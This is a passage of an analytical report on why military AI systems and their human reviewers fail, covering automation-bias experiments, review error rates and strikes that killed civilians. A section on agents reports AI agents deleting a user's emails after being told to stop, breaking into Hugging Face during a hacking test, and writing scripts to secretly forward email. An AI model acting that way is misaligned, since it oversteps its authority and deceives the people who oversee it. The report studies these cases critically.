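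Updates also make behaviour harder to foresee, because test results apply only to the version tested. Pierson wants officials to approve image recognition as a "living capability", with retraining and performance monitoring built into the approval. Whitworth described an NGA tool that lets troops train a new model in the field in hours or days instead of months. Fast retraining is a good remedy for stale data, but nobody can run thousands of varied, independent trials in the same few hours. Frequent updates therefore keep a model current but leave little evidence about how each version behaves, while a model left unchanged keeps its test record but becomes outdated. Monitoring can supply some of the missing evidence, but it detects a failure only after it has happened.

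Either approach needs people to do the testing. Tom's Hardware cites a March 2026 report by the Brennan Center for Justice, which found that Hegseth had halved the staff of the Pentagon's office for operational testing.

### Unwanted results without a fault

Some surprises occur even when the data are current and the software works as its designers intended. One cause is a goal that leaves out something the user cares about. For example, a program might rank aircraft for a strike by time, distance and fuel, and put a jet that is protecting a supply convoy at the top of the list. The ranking is correct by those three criteria, but the designers never told the program to keep the convoy covered, because any officer would take that for granted. They could add a rule about convoys, but officers take many other things for granted, and the designers will discover some of them only when the program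 fails to account for them.

A language model can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An early difference can change the rest of the answer. Engineers can make the software always pick the most probable word, which removes most of the variation, but rewording the question slightly may still change the answer.

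If a model answers a certain question correctly 90 percent of the time and five analysts each ask it once, the chance that all five get the right answer is about 59 percent (0.9^5), assuming the runs are independent. In the other 41 percent of cases, at least one analyst works from a wrong answer, perhaps without knowing that a colleague got a different one. GCSP, the Geneva institute that compared AI-enabled weapons with self-driving cars, considers this uncontrolled variation one reason why generative AI is highly unsuitable for weapons systems. The variation is less dangerous in a planning assistant whose drafts people check.

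Several programs can also produce an outcome that none of them would produce alone. World Economic Forum (2017) describes the bots that help edit Wikipedia. Each bot followed well-established rules and was meant to improve the encyclopaedia, but nobody coordinated their owners. Some pairs of bots undid each other's edits for years before anyone noticed. The bots were simple and anyone could read their code, so randomness and secrecy don't explain why people didn't foresee the conflicts. On a military map, one program might merge two radar tracks that it takes for the same vehicle while another separates them again, so a user would see one vehicle or two depending on when she looked.

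### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026 these problems appeared together in AI agents. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on making AI systems follow people's intentions, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but those trials did not limit how the agent could fail on her real inbox, which was much larger. The instruction to wait was apparently lost when the software condensed the emails to fit the model's working memory. The agent started deleting emails and carried on after she told it to stop.

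SmarterArticles also reports a study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 percent of thousands of test runs. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA in which 65 percent of companies had seen agents act beyond their intended scope. The survey counts companies that have seen this at least once, so it doesn't show how often agents do it.

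The most serious known case involved OpenAI, which has a Pentagon agreement for classified work. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called this an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The limits on how the agents could pursue their goal had failed. Paul Cragg, a security executive quoted in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, says that agents optimise for finishing the task and don't reliably understand boundaries that a human employee would take for granted.

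In November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make its models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. If it is right, a safety measure against one failure introduced another, but OpenAI says it is uncertain of the cause even after the event.

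Outsiders have even less information. The company Manifold Security collected 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause and 12 percent named the exact model and version. An agency therefore often cannot tell from the public record whether its own software has the same fault.

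These incidents happened in civilian settings, and an agent on a closed military network may be able to reach fewer systems. Even so, anyone who deploys an agent now has reason to expect that it will sometimes exceed its instructions. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) describes how several US banks have responded by giving their agents shorter working times and fewer credentials, and by separating them from critical systems. An agent without access to the payment system can't make an unexpected payment, whatever its instructions or training.

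### Whether people and other machines are any different

All four steps of the argument by Taddeo and colleagues also apply to people. A lieutenant's instructors may have taught her something false, nobody can list every mistake she might make, and she may follow an order to the letter and still produce a result her commander did not want. Armies deploy lieutenants despite these risks. In the Pentagon's comparison, human analysts misidentified 16 percent of objects. The argument therefore cannot establish that AI is uniquely unpredictable, or that an agency should do without it.

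AI systems make different errors from people. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, accept that AI systems can match or exceed people on average, but argue that the systems fail in ways that look nonsensical to a person. A supervisor who was once a junior analyst has a fair idea of when a tired analyst will make a mistake. Her experience helps her much less with a model that recognises a tank from one angle and classifies it as a bus from another. Stadelmann and colleagues add that such errors are predictable to someone who understands the statistics behind them, so a specialist may foresee a weakness that the supervisor would miss.

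Complex machines such as jet engines also surprise their makers, but an engine that runs safely at two temperatures will usually run safely at those in between, and engineers rely on this when they decide what to test. They cannot assume that an image model will handle everything between two pictures it got right. Assaad and Williams, writing about decisions to resort to force, argue that AI-enabled decision support adds complexity to a process that was already complex.

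An AI system's mistakes can also spread more widely than an analyst's. Twenty analysts with different training make different mistakes, and one may notice what another has missed. A single recognition model on a platform with over 100,000 users can put the same wrong label on every screen that shows the object. However, a fault in the model is easier to correct than the mistakes of many analysts, because engineers who find it can fix it for every user with one update, though the update will also need testing.

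## Why a human supervisor does not make the team predictable

Armed forces and agencies that cannot foresee all of an AI system's errors often have a person approve each output, on the assumption that this person will catch the mistakes. This works only if the reviewer has time to check, information that does not come from the machine, the skill to recognise a mistake and the authority to refuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets similar conditions for overseers in general. It adds that they should train on cases known to be wrong, and that those judged by how many cases they complete should not suffer in their careers for overriding the machine.

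A targeting cell may struggle to meet even the first condition. If 20 people shared the 1,000 recommendations an hour that Maven can reportedly produce, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation.

### How many errors get past a reviewer

Let *e* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *a* the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, and *o* the share of right outputs that she wrongly rejects. If the team reaches the right result whenever she rejects a wrong output, its error rate is:

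e × a + (1 − e) × o

The team's error rate depends heavily on what information the reviewer has. Suppose, for illustration, that *o* is zero and *e* is 10 percent, so that 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors. A reviewer with independent information, such as a fresh photograph, might accept 20 of those errors, while one who relies on the same faulty record as the machine might accept 90. The second team then makes four and a half times as many errors as the first, even though both use the same software and its error rate is known exactly. If a database still lists a school as a military building, as reportedly happened before the strike on Minab, a reviewer who checks only that database will not catch the error.

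Reviewers also add errors of their own. If the careful reviewer rejects 10 percent of the right outputs, she creates 90 new errors, and the total of 110 is worse than the machine's 100. The team does better than the machine alone only if:

(1 − e) × o < e × (1 − a)

With *e* at 10 percent and *a* at 20 percent, she must wrongly reject fewer than 8.9 percent of the right outputs. If the machine errs only 1 percent of the time, the limit drops to 0.8 percent, because there are fewer mistakes for her to catch and more right outputs she could reject. The formula counts all errors equally, but a commander would not. Rejecting a real missile launcher may mean losing the chance to strike it, while accepting a school as a target may kill children, so an army may reasonably tolerate a higher *o* to get a lower *a*.

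Engineers can estimate *e* from tests of the software, but *a* and *o* depend on the reviewer and her working conditions.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Analysts risk errors of omission when they review only what software has flagged.

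A related problem is complacency, where people watch a system less closely because it usually works. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software can therefore help less than its makers expect. If engineers reduce *e* from 10 to 4 percent, but the reassured reviewer accepts 60 percent of wrong outputs instead of 20 percent, the team's errors rise from 20 to 24 in 1,000, with *o* still at zero.

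People can also reject an algorithm's advice when they would do better to follow it, often after seeing it make a mistake. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. According to *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, people who had watched an algorithm err sometimes avoided it even when its forecasts were better than the alternative. This can do as much harm as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

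Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a system and how reliable it is in that situation. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* proposes judging it by whether people rely more on good recommendations than on bad ones. A reviewer who accepts everything accepts all the wrong outputs (*a* is 100 percent) and rejects none of the correct ones (*o* is zero). For a reviewer who rejects everything, the rates are reversed. Telling staff to be more sceptical leads them to catch more mistakes but also to reject more correct outputs. To lower both rates, they have to be able to tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

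### Experiments with wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in pictures as their own military's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was described as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

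People with the least background in AI changed their answer after an algorithm's advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence. People also switched slightly more often in the harder rounds and when they were told the adviser was well tested.

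Some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake, and the curve shows reliance more than bias. The curve also shows only averages. The main statistical model included the difficulty of the round, the type of adviser and people's practice scores, but it explained only about 2 percent of the variation in switching. An army could learn from this which conditions encourage reliance, but very little about how a particular reviewer will respond to a particular alert.

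Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of the rounds with an algorithm, and the civilians did so in 9.0 percent. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores.

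The researchers think military education and training in AI may explain the gap but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77 percent right in practice, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The civilians had also taken part three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools.

Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was labelled well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was labelled still in testing, while the label made almost no difference to the civilians. The researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the adviser labelled well tested was no more likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, but an officer who responds to such labels is well calibrated only if the supplier's claims are true.

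The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but this figure is hard to interpret. It counts people who kept their first answer after correct advice, many of whom were probably right already. Only about half of the advice was correct, so taken literally, the figure would mean that cadets ignored nearly all the correct advice they received.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. In a simulated drone mission, 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot warned them that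 it could be wrong, and it disagreed with them at random half the time.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 percent online. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72.1 percent before the advice to 53.8 percent after a disagreement. Online, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. People mostly gave up the answers they had been least sure of, so laziness is not the obvious explanation. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and they were not told during the mission whether it had been right.

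Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, which raises their rates somewhat compared with West Point's, but not enough to explain the gap. A more likely reason is that the cadets could check the advice against the aircraft and the guide, while the drone participants had only their memory of a symbol. An analyst who reads a machine's summary without seeing the underlying images is closer to the drone participants' position.

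Designers often plan to send a person only the cases in which the AI is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items of this kind, 76 of which the AI had got wrong. Seeing the AI's top two answers made people much more accurate on the items it had got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on those it had got wrong. They adopted its wrong answers more often than not, so *a* was high in the cases where designers were counting on human judgement.

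### Three military studies that disagree

Other experiments with military participants have produced mixed results on whether people trust AI too much. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. They then chose among five options that traded soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. After their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 48 percent changed their choice, with almost the same share for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their minds only because the researchers asked again. Still, the similar results for both advisers suggest that deference to a trusted colleague may explain the changes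 as much as any special faith in machines.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a real targeting system. According to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers expected to test widespread fears of automation bias but instead found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Explanations made participants less averse, but people who become more willing to accept good recommendations may also accept more bad ones.

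Soldiers may also pay very little attention to an AI aid. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra gave participants simulated battlefield choices about whether to shoot, with and without software that labels objects on a screen. Writing for the Australian Army Research Centre, the researchers question an assumption shared by optimists and pessimists that personnel will consider the output of such tools.

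These findings can all be correct because the participants, tasks and stakes differed. Even the direction of the reviewers' bias in a planned deployment is uncertain until someone tests the reviewers on the task they will do.

### Whether the team does better than its best member

The largest body of evidence comes from civilian work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23).

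The outcome depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment, people classifying birds in photographs got 81 percent right alone, the AI got 73 percent, and together they got 90 percent. In another task from the same research, spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55 percent right, the AI got 73 percent, and together they got 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

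In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their earlier work to cover generative AI, which produces text and images. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and included 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again showed a gain over people alone (0.53) and a loss against the better of the person or the AI working alone (0.35). The loss rests on only 171 results because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. The researchers' own sanity check covered 30 papers at each stage, so some extraction errors may remain.

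If law or policy requires a person to decide, an army has good reason to give that person AI, because the teams did better than people alone. But the teams did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, which undermines the claim that a human check will improve on whatever the machine produces.

An agency that knows only these averages can't tell whether its own team will gain or lose. In *AutoAnalysis*, about 93 percent of the variation among results came from real differences between experiments rather than chance.

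### The Air Force's planning trials

Results from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) are much more impressive. Henley (2025), writing for the Air Force wing that took part, reports that in the second trial, in 2025, software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams without it. The U.S. Department of War reports that two suppliers each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that these were as accurate as people's. It adds that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 percent.

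The third trial, in September 2025, involved American, British and Canadian operators and longer plans, such as routes for a bomber together with its refuelling and cyber support. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, from the US military's media service, reports initial results in which 97 percent of the best software's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made. The software could generate a plan in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that the 97 percent score came from the best of several tools, in a scenario that Air Force training does not usually cover.

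These figures compare the software's plans with people's, so they give a value for *e*, about 3 percent for the best tool, but don't show how often a person reviewing the software's plans would accept a bad one or reject a good one. Even a reviewer who caught every bad plan would have to reject fewer than about 3 percent of the good ones to improve on the software. People who produced viable plans only half the time might find that difficult, although recognising a flaw can be easier than making a plan without one.

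Later trials have not settled the question. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions in a follow-on experiment in May 2026, but the data analysis was still under way. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Executive Gov) quotes the trial's research lead, Elizabeth Frost, as saying that a well-designed team can free up an operator's attention, but gives no error rates.

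### Workload, rank and skill

More options also take longer to check. At ten seconds each, 6,000 solutions would take a person 16 hours and 40 minutes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents said that when they were short of time, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding the output. Some did not notice at the time that they had stopped checking properly, and others stayed active without thinking about the content. A record of an analyst's clicks would therefore be poor evidence that she had reviewed the output.

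Even careful reviewers can make more errors in total when they have more targets to review. Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes how people respond to targeting recommendations from how AI increases the number and speed of attacks. If a team erred in 2 percent of its decisions, it would make nearly seven errors a day at the Iran campaign's pace of about 340 targets a day.

There is less evidence on rank. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, using scenarios that differed in several features at once. The officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on its technical performance, how the military would use it and who would oversee it. The survey measured attitudes, and experienced officers may behave differently when they receive a real recommendation. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants and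 senior officers, because cadets' results may not apply to them.

Senior officers also influence *a* through their orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the command and not from an operator's bias. A junior analyst may have the formal authority to refuse a recommendation but hesitate to do so while a colonel is waiting for the strike.

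Reviewers' judgement can change as they work with AI. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased system kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and the bias also spread to ambiguous cases. These people had learned a mistake rather than lost a skill, but the effect on review is similar because a reviewer who has learned to judge from the machine gives a less independent second opinion. Vaccaro and colleagues say their combined results do not establish what happens to people's skills over longer periods.

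### Which remedies help

The West Point results are the best military evidence that training helps, but the cadets were also better at the task, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from training. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little background in AI relied on it more than those with almost none, which is a reason to be wary of short courses. Practice on a system's known errors seems more promising than general lessons about AI, because it teaches reviewers what that system's mistakes look like.

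Showing supervisors how confident the machine is would help if its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but Rabanser and colleagues found in tests of AI agents that it often did not. In the 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from either confidence displays or explanations. Their 2026 update links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but this analysis was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

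A clearer display can make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen designed to show a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt surer of their answers, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas, 2026) reports mixed results for remedies against overreliance in general, and suggests that some make it worse by implying that the AI is better suited to the task than it is.

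Another approach is to make people record a judgement before they see the machine's. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that performance on a face-matching task dropped steeply when the AI was wrong, and it cites preliminary evidence that recording a judgement first reduces overreliance. Holbrook and colleagues also recommend giving people time to deliberate before the advice arrives. But their own participants had answered first and still reversed most of the answers that the robot disputed. A first judgement probably protects people only when they have evidence to support it. This approach also takes time, because the reviewer has to do the whole task herself, so a busy targeting cell could use it only for selected decisions.

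Giving reviewers better access to evidence has stronger support. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court files with an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they worked 24 to 34 percent faster, depending on the legal requirement they were checking. The citations let them compare the AI's answer with the original document. An analyst could likewise check an AI's answer against a recent photograph, but if the AI cited an outdated database, she would find the same error there.

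Agencies could also divide the work, so that software searches wide areas for new buildings and an analyst uses other sources to establish what each one is for. *AutoAnalysis* links this kind of division to better results than people alone achieve, and better results than either people or software alone, whichever performs better. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant. But when the work is divided, nobody repeats the software's search, so a building it misses may go unnoticed.

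An agency can test which of these measures works for its own staff by slipping known errors into their ordinary workload and counting how many they accept. This would directly estimate *a*, but only for those reviewers, that software version and that pace of work.

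## Operational failures and whether they could have been foreseen

Without published results from such tests, most evidence of how human-machine teams fail in the field comes from strikes that killed the wrong people. Journalists, investigators and survivors have reconstructed several of these strikes. The important questions in each case are what went wrong, what the machine contributed, and whether anyone could have predicted the rate of such failures, their type, or that particular failure.

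### Patriot missiles in 2003

Such failures predate machine learning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software followed fixed rules rather than learning from data. It classified the Tornado, which was returning to its base in Kuwait, as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and fired.

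A British board of inquiry blamed a combination of very broad software criteria for recognising such missiles, an identification signal on the Tornado that was probably not working, and crew training that had paid too little attention to false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that the equipment for telling friend from foe had also performed poorly in exercises. This kind of failure was therefore foreseeable in enough detail for commanders to act on it, though nobody could have predicted which aircraft a battery would hit.

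### A vehicle in Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the British monitoring group Airwars, describes an attack about 300 metres away on a farm labourer named Barakat and two friends, who were on their way home from an olive press. Most US surveillance was watching the compound, and the people monitoring it missed the friends' vehicle, but Maven's image-recognition software detected it. The ground commander called in the attack, which killed the two friends and took off Barakat's right arm.

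Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but has never released the results. What the commander knew about the vehicle when he gave the order is not public either.

If the three men were labourers, as Barakat says, the software still worked as intended, since it was supposed to find vehicles and it found one that people had overlooked. The error was in treating the vehicle as a threat, a judgement that seems to have been the commander's. Maven still contributed to the outcome, because the vehicle would probably have driven on if nobody had noticed it.

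Better detection can lead to more wrongful attacks even if commanders' judgement stays the same. Suppose 100 civilian vehicles pass near a series of raids. Without software, a team notices 50 of them and its commanders mistake 10 percent of those for threats, making five errors. If software raises the number noticed to 90, the same error rate produces nine errors. The team will also find more enemy vehicles, which is why armies want the software.

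Anyone planning the raid could have predicted this kind of error, since civilians use village roads at night even in wartime. To estimate how often it happens, someone would have to record how many of the vehicles Maven detected near raids carried civilians. The US military keeps secret even the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven assisted.

### The 2024 strikes in Iraq

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a deadly drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped identify the threats. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from that night's strikes and sent al-Rawi's family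 a letter of condolence. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) argues that no armed force had previously acknowledged killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike.

Whether AI assisted this strike is in dispute. A military spokesperson first told Airwars that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point" in the targeting, then said that the military had no way of knowing whether the strike was among the 85 that Moore had described. Both statements could be true if the investigators never looked for AI. Airwars, which has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm, says that they do not examine the technology used to choose targets.

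It is also unclear what failed. Al-Rawi was beside the car, so US forces may have hit the car they meant to hit. If so, the identification was correct, and the failure was in judging who was nearby or in accepting the risk to them. If they hit the wrong car, image recognition may have contributed. Either way, military planners could have foreseen a death of this kind, because they routinely estimate the danger to bystanders.

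The rate is harder to establish. Up to three civilians and up to five medical workers from an Iranian-backed force were reportedly killed. Dividing any of these numbers by 85 would give a rate for the night's strikes as a whole, but would not show whether AI made them more or less dangerous. That would require comparing strikes that used AI with similar ones that did not, and the military says it can't tell which strikes used AI.

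### Somalia before and after Maven

Where records of individual strikes are missing, researchers can compare the periods before and after an army began using AI. Shabibi did this for Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at an airbase used by US special forces. Developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased after Maven's introduction, and he found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

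Looser rules on strikes may also have contributed to the rise. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants, although the White House would not confirm it. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also moved approval for strikes away from the White House and allowed lower-level commanders to authorise them.

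The number of strikes rose almost at once. Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* (2019) cites Amnesty International's count of 34 strikes in 2017 after the declaration, more than in the previous five years combined. Amnesty counted 47 in 2018 and 24 in the first two months of 2019. One would expect looser rules and more strikes to lead to more civilian deaths even without new software.

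The explanation from officials at US Africa Command, which carried out the strikes, was that Somali forces had become more capable and were gathering information that led to more targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). But a senior Somali security official told a reporter for The Nation's *Death From Above* that there was "not enough intelligence to justify kinetic strikes", meaning attacks with weapons. Software that recognises vehicles in drone video can't make up for a lack of intelligence about who is in them.

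The months from April to November 2017 could help separate the effect of the rules from that of the software, because US forces worked under the looser rules but without Maven. If civilian deaths per strike stayed level after December, the rules would be the better explanation. If they rose again, Maven would be a more plausible cause. The comparison would still be weak because each period contains only a few dozen strikes, so a single strike that killed a family could reverse the result. The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US forces have killed between 91 and 167 civilians in Somalia since 2007.

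The date of Maven's arrival also doesn't show when people began to rely on it, because special operators in Somalia disconnected the software at first. Later changes in the number of strikes seem to follow policy more closely than technology. ProPublica reports 21 US strikes in Somalia in 2024, President Biden's last year in office, and at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term.

Shabibi's analysis is therefore stronger evidence that Maven didn't make strikes safer than that it made them more dangerous. Maven may still have made strikes safer, since looser rules could have hidden the benefit. The rule change alone made an increase in civilian deaths foreseeable, because the old rule existed to prevent them.

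### Target generation in Gaza

Israel has used software to propose targets in Gaza on a much larger scale. Airwars describes two systems, the Gospel and Lavender. The Gospel used machine learning to produce potential targets so quickly that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory". Lavender identified people, and at one stage listed 37,000 as potential targets because of their apparent links to Hamas. An Israeli intelligence source said he would spend 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human", apart from giving a stamp of approval.

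Accounts conflict over what the software decides. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and has described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. Most of the public detail comes from unnamed officers who spoke to journalists, and outsiders cannot inspect the systems. According to Airwars, Israel has never officially accepted that it killed civilians in strikes on targets identified by AI.

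The two descriptions may be closer than they seem, because a database works as a target list if officers treat it as one. At 20 seconds per name, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Twenty seconds leaves no time to look for independent evidence about anyone. If 1 percent of the names were wrong, the list would contain 370 people who did not belong on it.

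A reviewer who approves everything corrects none of the machine's errors, so an army that has measured the machine's error rate on a sample of names knows roughly how many people it will wrongly select. If the officer's account is typical, the army could have predicted how many wrong selections there would be in Gaza and of what kind, but not which particular selections would be wrong.

### The strike on the Minab school

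Much more is known about the missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. The most detailed account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's interviews with officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The officials said two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds because of an accumulation of small decisions.

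The investigation remains unpublished. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials planned to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, and there was no sign of it in the weeks that followed. Outsiders therefore rely largely on unnamed people for information about the causes, and some of those people may want to shift the blame.

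Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, 182 people in all, while Military Times gives a total of at least 168. The prosecutor in Minab later listed 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and 7 parents, according to Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab*. Amnesty International also counts 156, including 120 children. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. The lower totals are close to one another and seem more reliable than the early count of 182 because the prosecutor's includes a breakdown.

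### A record that nobody corrected

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and an IRGC naval installation was still less than 100 yards away. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had a website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

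In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the US military uses to develop targets, so the remark never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times over the following years without updating the database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). When the war began, the database still described the building as an IRGC facility.

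The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that MIDB's more automated replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

The age of the images may explain less than it seems to. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls, the separate entrance and the pitch were already visible. Someone who saw such an image without a label might have recognised a school, but a reviewer who had just read "IRGC facility" could easily have taken the pitch for part of a barracks.

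### Why every review passed the target

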